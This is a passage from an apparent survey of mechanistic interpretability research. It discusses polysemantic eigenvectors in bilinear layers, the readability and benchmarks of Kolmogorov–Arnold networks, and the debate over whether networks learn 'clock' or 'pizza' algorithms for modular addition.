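The number of terms overstates the problem because the terms are not independent. If each layer is 256 wide, three layers produce all 526 trillion coefficients from about 400,000 weights. The method for χ-nets and tensor similarity both work with the layers directly and never list the terms. But they answer particular questions, such as which directions matter or whether two networks differ, and don't give a person a description of the whole computation. Elhage and colleagues describe a similar limit with their one-layer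 models, which they understand in the way one might understand a giant linear regression. They know how the algorithm works, but it is too large to keep in mind.

Exactness alone is also easy to get. *TensorLens* (2026) rewrites a standard transformer, including its softmax, LayerNorm and activation functions, as a single linear operation. But this operation depends on the input, so a new text gives a new tensor. A bilinear layer has the advantage that its coefficients are the same for every input.

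### Eigenvectors with more than one meaning

Even in a single layer, the eigenvectors may not correspond to features. Pearce and colleagues concede that the eigenvectors are not guaranteed to be monosemantic, and suspect that this is partly because eigenvectors must be at right angles to each other. Features in superposition are not at right angles, so the eigenvectors cannot match all of them.

Two features are enough to show this. Suppose that feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), feature 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the output is the sum of their squared strengths:

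x₁² + (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)²

The matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. The eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue, (0.89, 0.45), lies exactly halfway between the two features and responds equally to both, so it is polysemantic even though the decomposition is exact. The other eigenvector responds to the difference between the features.

If two features are at right angles and equally important, the weights don't determine their directions. For example, if the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output is x₁² + x₂², and every direction in the plane is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Nearly equal eigenvalues cause a similar problem, because a slight change in the weights can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle.

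One response is to interpret the whole plane instead of its axes. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) analyses a network's activations with an autoencoder whose units are quadratic, like the outputs of a bilinear layer. Each unit can describe a space of several dimensions, such as one where the first digits of a year lie on a circle. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that such spaces are common in language models. It also finds that the spaces are stable even when the individual directions within them are not, as the example with equal eigenvalues would suggest.

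Pearce and colleagues instead suggest decomposing a bilinear layer's weights into a long list of directions that need not be at right angles, as sparse autoencoders do with activations. This might recover the two overlapping features in the example. But a matrix with two positive eigenvalues is a sum of two squares in infinitely many ways, so one cannot tell from the formula for one output which directions are the features. That would require further evidence, such as other outputs that use the same features or data on which features occur together.

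Few researchers have worked on these problems. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (August 2026) counted only three substantive works that use tensor methods for interpretability, including the one by Pearce and colleagues.

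## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A bilinear layer always combines its inputs by multiplication, and its weights determine which inputs it multiplies. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), in which training also determines the nonlinear functions. Each connection has its own function of one variable, which a person can plot and perhaps recognise.

### A curve on every connection

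In an ordinary layer, every unit applies the same activation function σ to a weighted sum of its inputs. A KAN layer applies a separate trained function φ_ji to each input i for each unit j, and the unit only adds:

Ordinary layer: y_j = σ(Σ w_ji x_i + b_j)

KAN layer: y_j = Σ φ_ji(x_i)

Each curve is a fixed smooth function plus a spline, both with trainable weights. The spline is a sum of narrow, smooth humps spaced along the input range, and training adjusts the height of each hump. If a grid divides the range into G intervals, a cubic spline has G + 3 humps. A finer grid therefore allows more detailed curves but needs more parameters.

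Multiplication shows how such a network computes. Since xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, two hidden units are enough:

| Unit | Curves on its incoming connections | Value for x = 3, y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit, u | x and y | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Second hidden unit, v | x² and y² | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| Output | u²/2 and −v/2 | 12.5 − 6.5 = 6 |

Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on this task and found linear and quadratic curves that fit this method. But a KAN of the same size could instead use the identity behind the bilinear negation circuit, (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. For positive numbers, it could add the logarithms of x and y and take the exponential of the sum, which needs only one hidden unit. A reader can tell which method a network uses from its curves, but not from the formula xy. A later version, *KAN 2.0* (2024), added units that multiply directly.

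### What the theorem does not promise

The design takes its name from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. They proved that any continuous function of n variables on a bounded domain can be built from functions of one variable and addition:

f(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_qp(x_p))

Here p runs from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1. This is a KAN with one hidden layer of 2n + 1 units. For two variables, it has five hidden units and 15 curves.

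The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem allows the curves to be non-smooth, and even fractal, so it does not guarantee that a small KAN can represent every function. A fractal curve has detail at every scale, so a spline with a finite grid cannot reproduce it exactly, and a person could hardly recognise it as a familiar function. For this reason, machine-learning researchers had largely dismissed the theorem as useless in practice.

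Liu and colleagues reply that most functions in science are smooth and consist of simpler steps, and that more layers can keep the curves smooth. For example, a KAN with three layers of curves can compute exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) using only squares, sines and an exponential, but there may be no smooth version with two layers. They know of no equivalent theorem for deeper networks. They proved that if a smooth version exists, the error of a KAN with cubic splines can fall as 1/G⁴, where G is the number of intervals in each spline, so doubling G would divide the error by 16. In one test, the error fell roughly as 1/G³. They leave open whether smooth versions exist for tasks like language, and whether training would find them.

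### From curves to a formula

A freshly trained KAN usually has too many active curves to read. Liu and colleagues therefore add a training penalty based on the size of each curve, defined as its average absolute output over the data. The penalty includes both the sum of the sizes and their entropy, which is lower when a few curves account for most of the total. Two curves of size 1 have the same sum as one curve of size 2 and one of size 0, but their entropy is 0.69 instead of 0. Without the entropy term, the networks kept many duplicate curves.

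They then prune every hidden unit whose largest incoming or outgoing curve is smaller than 0.01. Finally, they replace each remaining curve with a known function f, such as a sine or a logarithm, in the form c·f(ax + b) + d, and train the constants further. This procedure recovered the structure of several formulas:

| Formula | Units per layer before pruning | Units per layer after pruning |
|---|---|---|
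| xy | 2, 5, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| x/y, for positive numbers | 2, 5, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| exp(sin(πx) + y²) | 2, 5, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²) | 4, 3, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 1, 1 |

For the third formula, the final constants matched the true ones to the two decimals shown.

The method combines a new architecture with a training penalty and analysis after training, so the architecture might not be responsible for the result. Liu and colleagues also trained networks with ordinary weight matrices and a trainable curve in each neuron. On the same formulas, these networks were much harder to read, which suggests that the architecture matters. The researchers suspect that the weight matrices leave the curves too much freedom.

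Pruned KANs can also be smaller than people expect. The formula for adding velocities in special relativity is (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues' construction needed five layers of curves, but training found a KAN with two. They point out that two layers are also enough for a trick physicists use, which is to convert each velocity into a quantity called rapidity, add the rapidities and convert the sum back. The trick needs only one hidden unit, but the pruned network kept two, so it is unclear whether the network had found the trick.

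### Knots, and formulas nobody knows

The best-known demonstration concerns knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. A knot invariant is a quantity that stays the same when one deforms the loop without cutting it. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained an ordinary network with about 300,000 parameters to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others. That network was right 78.0% of the time. A KAN with one hidden unit, 31 curves and about 200 parameters was right 81.6% of the time.

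Liu and colleagues report that, soon after they released the paper, another laboratory reached 80% accuracy with an ordinary network of only 60 parameters, so most of the reduction in parameters did not require a KAN.

They also looked for a formula for the signature. Mathematicians had already used DeepMind's results to derive a simple ratio of three invariants that gives the right signature 83.1% of the time. The best formula extracted automatically from a KAN scored 84.0%, but it is a long mixture of sines, tangents and exponentials. When the researchers assumed that the formula was a ratio of polynomials, they got one that resembles the mathematicians' and scores 82.8%. Someone who did not know the mathematicians' formula would have had less reason to make this assumption.

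The same problem arises in their physics examples. In one, the true boundary between two kinds of quantum state is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0. Dividing every term of the KAN's formula by the coefficient of αE, to make the two easier to compare, gives

αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 + 0.07E² + 0.03E + 0.17α² + 0.04α = 0

This formula classifies 99.0% of the states correctly. A reader who knows the true formula can cross out the last four terms, but others might mistake the α² term for a real effect. In a harder example, the true formula contains a hyperbolic cosine. Fixing one set of curves to this function gave 96.6% accuracy, but an earlier version with a sine and a hyperbolic tangent in its place had reached 97.7%, so choosing by accuracy alone would have led to the wrong functions.

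Recovering a known formula is much easier to judge than finding a new one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their open-ended search for relations among knot invariants found nothing new. One of the relations it recovered is true by definition.

A formula that fits the data may also fail to describe the network. Replacing the learned curves with formulas and retraining the constants produces a new model, which may predict the data better than the original or behave differently on unusual inputs. To find out what the original network does, one has to check that each replacement preserves the network's behaviour.

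### Comparisons at equal size and equal compute

*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared KANs with ordinary networks that had either the same number of parameters or used the same amount of arithmetic. KANs did better on seven of eight symbolic formulas when the number of parameters was equal, but the two were about even when the amount of arithmetic was equal. Ordinary networks did better on six of eight general machine-learning datasets and on all the image and audio datasets.

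The two kinds of comparison differ because splines take a lot of arithmetic. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) compares a KAN and an ordinary network with just over 800,000 parameters each. The KAN needs about 52.9 million operations per input, and the ordinary network needs 1.63 million.

Yu and colleagues also gave ordinary networks spline activation functions. These networks matched or beat KANs on every formula, so the KANs' accuracy seems to come from the splines and not from putting them on connections. But Liu and colleagues' comparison suggests that readability depends on where the curves are, so a KAN's accuracy on formulas is little evidence about whether its design makes it readable.

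Other comparisons favour KANs. *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024) found them more accurate with a similar number of parameters, though they needed more arithmetic. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found that they had higher test accuracy on 9 of 12 datasets. The choice of baseline can explain some of this disagreement. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) found that a KAN clearly beat an ordinary network with default settings on a physics problem. When the ordinary network had a different activation function and a tuned learning rate, which of the two did better depended on whether training was measured in passes through the data or in seconds.

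KANs may also be poor at memorising. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) gave 60,000 images of handwritten digits random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. Wide ordinary networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on these training images, while all the KANs stayed below 20% (guessing gives 10%). Poor memorisation could help a KAN ignore noise in scientific data, but it could hurt a language model, which has to learn many arbitrary facts.

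### Different formulas from the same data

A readable formula is less useful if another training run gives a different one. Liu and colleagues found that some random starting points led to a larger pruned network than necessary. Training can also fail outright. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), a few of the KANs trained from 468 starting points had very large errors, while an ordinary network was fairly stable.

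In *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) studied the step that turns curves into formulas. The usual method replaces each curve separately with the known function that fits it best. They report that small changes to the random starting point, the network's width or the pruning often changed the chosen functions and the final formula.

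One reason is that very different functions can look alike over a short range. For example, a shifted and stretched cosine closely follows x² between −1 and 1:

| x | x² | 8 − 8 cos(x/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 16 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.7 |

If the training data stay between −1 and 1, a slight change in the trained curve can decide which of two formulas fits it better, even though the formulas make very different predictions for larger inputs. Fitting a formula to each curve separately also ignores how an error in one affects the others.

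Sovrano and colleagues instead try each candidate function inside the network, train the whole network briefly, and keep the candidate with the lowest loss. In their best case, this reduced the typical test error by 99.8%, and the formulas were generally more consistent. But they tested the method on physics equations with known answers. It is also slow. With 20 candidates and 100 training steps for each, the 31 curves of the knot network would take 62,000 steps. They also propose a faster version that learns during training which candidates to prefer.

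### Nearly a million curves in a language model

Language models have far more curves. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) replaced each MLP layer of a six-layer transformer with a KAN layer and trained the model on 60,000 short conversations in which it speaks as a fish. Each KAN layer has 384 inputs and 384 outputs, so the six layers have 884,736 curves in total.

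Only 0.4% of the curves were inactive, and 88% were clearly not straight lines. The researchers took the 50 most active curves in each layer and tried to fit them with six simple functions, such as a cubic or a sigmoid. They counted a fit as successful if it explained over 99% of the curve's variation. They then repeated this with finer grids:

| Grid intervals | Loss on held-out text | Curves with a simple fit |
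|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 13.3% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 1% |

With two intervals, every curve is a mixture of the same six shapes, so it cannot be very complicated. Even in an untrained model with this grid, about 63% of the curves had a simple fit. Training made the curves simpler, but much of their apparent readability came from the coarse grid. The coarse grid also gave the lowest loss, so there was no reason to choose a finer one in this model. However, Liu and colleagues found in a small example that when the grid is too coarse, the network combines many simple curves to compute what one curve could, which makes it harder to interpret.

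Overall statistics, such as the share of curves that bend, were similar for three starting points and for a second model trained on child-directed and transcribed speech. This does not show that different runs learn the same circuits.

Even after pruning, the model was too large for a person to read. Alves and Vicente could remove 20–25% of the curves with almost no increase in loss, but more than 660,000 remained. An ordinary model tolerated about as much pruning of its MLP neurons.

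The language model's inputs are also harder to interpret. Each input to the knot network is an invariant with a known definition, whereas each input in the language model is a coordinate of the residual stream. Knowing that one coordinate affects another through a cubic curve explains little without knowing what both represent. The curves give the coordinates a privileged basis, but a coordinate can still be polysemantic. A single KAN layer also cannot multiply two inputs, as the example with xy shows, so a circuit that combines two features in this way has to involve other parts of the model.

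*Understanding AI from the Inside* says that nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated KANs at the scale of large language models. In small language models, Alves and Vicente's spline KAN, the most readable version, chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about 59% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an ordinary model. A variant with trainable polynomials scored 62.8%, but it has the same weight matrices as an ordinary MLP layer and differs only in its activation functions, which makes it close to the design that Liu and colleagues found hard to read.

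## Whether design changes the algorithm: modular addition

A network redesigned to be easier to read may do the same computation as an ordinary one in a tidier form, or it may learn a different method. It is hard to tell which in a language model, because nobody knows in enough detail what the ordinary model does. Addition modulo p is a better test, because researchers have trained many architectures on it and worked out much of what they learn. The network adds two whole numbers a and b, both less than p, and gives the remainder after division by p, as in the BIMT experiment, where p was 59. Researchers disagree about whether the architectures share one algorithm.

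### Addition as rotation

Numbers can be added modulo 12 by adding angles on a clock face. Each number n is at the angle 30° × n, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. These angles add up to 450°, which is a full turn past 90°, the angle of 3. This matches the remainder when 7 + 8 = 15 is divided by 12.

A network can store an angle θ as two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. Two trigonometric identities then add the angles:

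cos(θa + θb) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

sin(θa + θb) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb

For 7 and 8, the stored pairs are (−0.87, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.87). The identities give 0 and 1, which is the point at 90°. The network can then score every possible answer c by

cos(θa + θb − θc) = cos(θa + θb) cos θc + sin(θa + θb) sin θc

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. It is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so an output matrix can compute it as the last step. The only nonlinear step is multiplying the values for a by those for b.

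When p is large, using a single circle produces near-ties between answers. With p = 113, neighbouring points are 3.2° apart, and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. A network can avoid this by using several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number n has the angle 360° × kn/p, so two answers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another.

### Evidence from a trained transformer

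In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method in a one-layer transformer with p = 113. They trained the transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these pairs first and learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking.

The trained network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, and the number next to it scores about −2. A weighted sum of the five cosine formulas explained 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency.

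Nanda and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the network. When they removed everything from the scores except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably. The neurons' activations affect the scores almost entirely through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

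This is strong evidence that the network represents the sum on five circles and uses them to produce its answer. It is weaker evidence about how the network computes that representation from a and b, because the attention and MLP layers both contribute to the computation.

Some quite different designs also learn to add this way. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network, and changing the network's weights confirmed that the frequencies matter for accuracy. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) restricted transformer weights to two or three values. The resulting algorithms were similar to the usual one, but noise made them look less interpretable.

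### Averaging instead of multiplying

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that changing the attention layer can change the algorithm. They trained transformers with p = 59 and replaced each head's table of attention shares, M, with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a table of ones. They call α the attention rate. At α = 1, attention works normally. It can help to multiply a by b, because it multiplies the content it copies by shares that also depend on the input. At α = 0, the shares are constant, so the attention layer can only add up the vectors for a and b.

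Zhong and colleagues call the rotation algorithm the clock. In the network with constant attention, they found another method, which they call the pizza because it uses the inside of the circle. It starts by averaging the two vectors. For 7 and 8 on the clock face, the average is (−0.68, −0.68), which lies at 225°, half of 450°. In general, the sum-to-product identities give

(cos θa + cos θb)/2 = cos((θa − θb)/2) cos((θa + θb)/2)

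(sin θa + sin θb)/2 = cos((θa − θb)/2) sin((θa + θb)/2)

The two right-hand factors form a vector of length 1, so the average has length |cos((θa − θb)/2)|. Its direction is half the sum of the angles, or exactly opposite if the cosine is negative:

| Pair | Answer | Direction of the average | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 3 | 225° | 0.97 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 45° | 0.97 |
| 0 and 3 | 3 | 45° | 0.71 |
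| 5 and 10 | 3 | 225° | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

All pairs with the answer 3 lie on one line through the centre, at 45° or 225°. Doubling either angle gives 90°. The network can do the doubling with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. If the average is (x, y) and its length is r, then

|x| − |y| ≈ r cos(θa + θb)

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ r sin(θa + θb)

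For 7 and 8, these give 0 and 0.97, which again points to 3. The score for an answer c is then approximately

|cos((θa − θb)/2)| cos(θa + θb − θc)

This is the clock's score multiplied by the length of the average. The last two rows of the table show the method's weakness. Opposite vectors cancel, so 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 end up at the same point even though their answers differ. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a very weak signal.

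Using several circles helps because a pair of inputs that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another. The network with constant attention was right 32.8% of the time with only one circle left and 91.4% of the time with three. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three.

The pizza algorithm is easiest to see in an even simpler design, which has no attention and passes the sum of the embeddings through two hidden ReLU layers. Zhong and colleagues traced the computation in one such network down to its weights. Most hidden neurons were used for only one circle, and the 44 used for the first circle together closely approximated the cosine of the doubled angle. Removing the second ReLU slightly lowered the loss. In this case, a simpler architecture did give a circuit that a person could follow from the weights.

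### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between a score's gradient with respect to the vector for a and its gradient with respect to the vector for b. It is 1 if the network uses only the sum of the two vectors, and generally lower if it multiplies them. Distance irrelevance takes the right answers' scores, finds their standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b, averages this over all differences, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is low for a pizza, whose scores depend mainly on a − b, and higher for a clock:

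| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The first measure partly reflects the architecture. Constant attention adds the two vectors before the first nonlinearity (though the second number also has a direct path), so nearly symmetric gradients are not surprising. The scores are better evidence. When the researchers kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%.

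The same comparison applies to Nanda's network. If its scores followed the pizza formula on every circle, the best fit without the length factor could explain only 8/π², or 81%, of the variation. The actual fit explained 95%, so the network's output is closer to a clock's than to a pizza's.

Across many one-layer networks, those with low attention rates usually learned the pizza algorithm and those with high rates usually learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp transition between the two. The transition came at a higher attention rate in wider networks, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. But architecture doesn't fully determine which algorithm a network learns. After several tries, the researchers found a network of width 1,024 with ordinary attention that counted as a pizza on both measures.

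These results also leave out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which nobody has explained in the same detail.

### Weights that can be written down

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used an architecture simple enough to solve without training. It has no attention, and its activation function squares each neuron's input, so, like a bilinear layer, it can multiply directly. A neuron in this kind of solution has two phases, φ and ψ, which set the angles it responds to most strongly. Its activation is

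h = (cos(θa − φ) + cos(θb − ψ))²

and its weight to answer c is cos(θc − φ − ψ). Expanding the square gives a product of two cosines, which equals

2 cos(θa − φ) cos(θb − ψ) = cos(θa + θb − φ − ψ) + cos(θa − θb − φ + ψ)

The first term on the right contains the sum the network needs. If many neurons have phases spread evenly and independently around the circle, the unwanted terms cancel in the output. The average contribution to the score is then ½ cos(θa + θb − θc), which is the clock's formula apart from the constant.

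*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes the construction as exact in the infinite-width limit. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports that the construction reaches 100% accuracy and that trained networks find similar weights. Gromov found that the same weights work with other activation functions, but had no proof, and GELU needed a very large width.

The phases matter as much as the activation function. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the average contribution becomes

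cos²((θa − θb)/2) cos(θa + θb − θc)

This is the pizza algorithm's formula with the length squared. So the same architecture can produce clock-like or pizza-like scores, depending on whether each neuron's two phases match.

The construction shows that these weights solve the task, but not why training would produce them. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explain this using the margin, which is the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer for weights of a given size. Training tends to increase the margin, and they prove that in networks like Gromov's, the largest margin comes from sinusoidal neurons that together cover every frequency. They also construct a network that solves the task with neurons that aren't each limited to a few frequencies, so the task alone doesn't require this solution.

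*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) adds a reason to expect such solutions to work on new pairs. It bounds the error, and the bound gets tighter as the margin grows relative to the weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how each neuron settles on one frequency. The frequencies compete during training, and the one that dominates depends on their initial strengths and on how well their phases are aligned. The circles a neuron uses can therefore depend on chance even when the general form of the solution is predictable.

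### The case for one algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks, pizzas and ordinary MLPs are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one work out a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

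In their account, the neurons for one frequency favour a group of answers that lie close together on that circle. The neurons for another frequency favour a different group, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. This works even when p is prime, and so has no smaller factors to give exact remainders. When the modulus was 66, networks tended to use frequencies that do give exact remainders, which fits the comparison.

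Their theory also explains why a few circles are enough. For p = 59, their formula guarantees that five circles with randomly chosen frequencies of equal strength give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than 10% of the maximum score. For p = 5,900, nine circles are enough for the same guarantee.

The number of circles does depend on the architecture. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings uses about p/2 frequencies, or 29 for p = 59. Adding either trainable embeddings or another hidden layer reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why. The number of circles makes a large difference to a person interpreting the network, even if the algorithm on each circle is the same.

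Their evidence for a shared algorithm comes from fitting curves to neurons in networks of many sizes, depths and training settings. In the first layer, before the activation function, most neurons closely follow cos(θa − φ) + cos(θb − ψ), the same sum that Gromov's neurons square. This is true even in networks with ordinary attention, where the clock algorithm would have multiplied the inputs before this layer. In many of these networks, the researchers could replace the neurons with the fitted curves without reducing accuracy. To fit later layers of transformers, they also needed terms that depend directly on a + b.

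Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that constant and ordinary attention lead to the same representations. They group first-layer neurons by frequency and study each group as a whole. If each neuron's two phases match, the group's inputs form a flat disc, the set of vector sums that the pizza uses. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the angles of a and b separate. Under their assumptions, the single circle of a true clock cannot occur.

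They tested this on a pizza network and a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They examined one frequency group in each network, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of its variation, as expected for a disc. An MLP that received the two embeddings concatenated instead of added needed four dimensions, as a torus does.

They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most strongly. In transformers with constant or ordinary attention, these pairs clustered near a = b, which indicates matching phases. The statistical distance (0 for identical distributions) was about 0.02 to 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, and about 0.17 to 0.21 between either kind and the MLP with separate embeddings. Counting the holes in the representations, which distinguishes a disc from a circle or a torus, also gave similar results for the two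 kinds of transformer.

Other results in the same paper fit the claim less well. Gradient symmetricity still separated the two kinds of transformer by a distance of 0.78, although individual networks overlapped. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also had a term that depends directly on a + b, as neurons in a clock should. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. In an appendix, they conclude from Zhong's measures that both kinds of transformer are far from vector addition, which is hard to reconcile with the disc.

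### What counts as the same algorithm

The two sides partly disagree about words:

| | Two networks use the same algorithm if | Clock and pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | they combine the inputs by the same operations | Different |
| McCracken and colleagues | they follow the same general plan, whatever the weights do in detail | Same |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | their neuron groups form the same shape, or one shape is a linear projection of the other | Same |

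The second definition is compatible with the first. McCracken and colleagues compare clocks and pizzas to programs that carry out the same search with different data structures, so clocks and pizzas could share a plan but carry it out differently. The third definition is too broad for predicting what a network will do. Projecting a torus onto a disc moves every opposite pair to the centre, so a network with a disc has trouble with inputs that a network with a torus can handle.

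Researchers also disagree on the factual question of whether networks with ordinary attention rely on multiplication before the MLP layer. Zhong's measures can't settle this. Gromov's construction has scores that don't depend on a − b, although its neurons start by adding. Zhong and colleagues also found high distance irrelevance in an MLP with separate embeddings and no attention. A high value may therefore indicate a torus instead of a clock.

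The disc doesn't settle the question either. If it were a complete explanation, a network reduced to one circle would fail when a and b are nearly opposite each other on that circle. But when Zhong and colleagues reduced their ordinary-attention network to one circle, its accuracy did not depend on the distance between a and b. The remaining 1% of the variation may matter more than its size suggests, or the frequency group that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined may not be typical.

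A direct test would be to keep a single circle in one network with ordinary attention and replace the input to each first-layer neuron with its best fit of the form cos(θa − φ) + cos(θb − ψ). This would remove any product that attention had computed. If the scores for nearly opposite pairs then fell sharply, the network was relying on that product, as a clock does. Otherwise, it was not a clock, and the phases would show whether it used a torus.

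McCracken and colleagues' replacement experiment was similar, but it measured the accuracy of whole networks. Clocks and pizzas can both reach 100% accuracy with several circles, so the replacement could turn one into the other without changing accuracy. Detecting that change requires examining the scores on a single circle.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a more general method, which estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either. The old names remain in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the clock and the pizza as evidence that one task can have several algorithmic solutions, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes Nanda's network as a clock.
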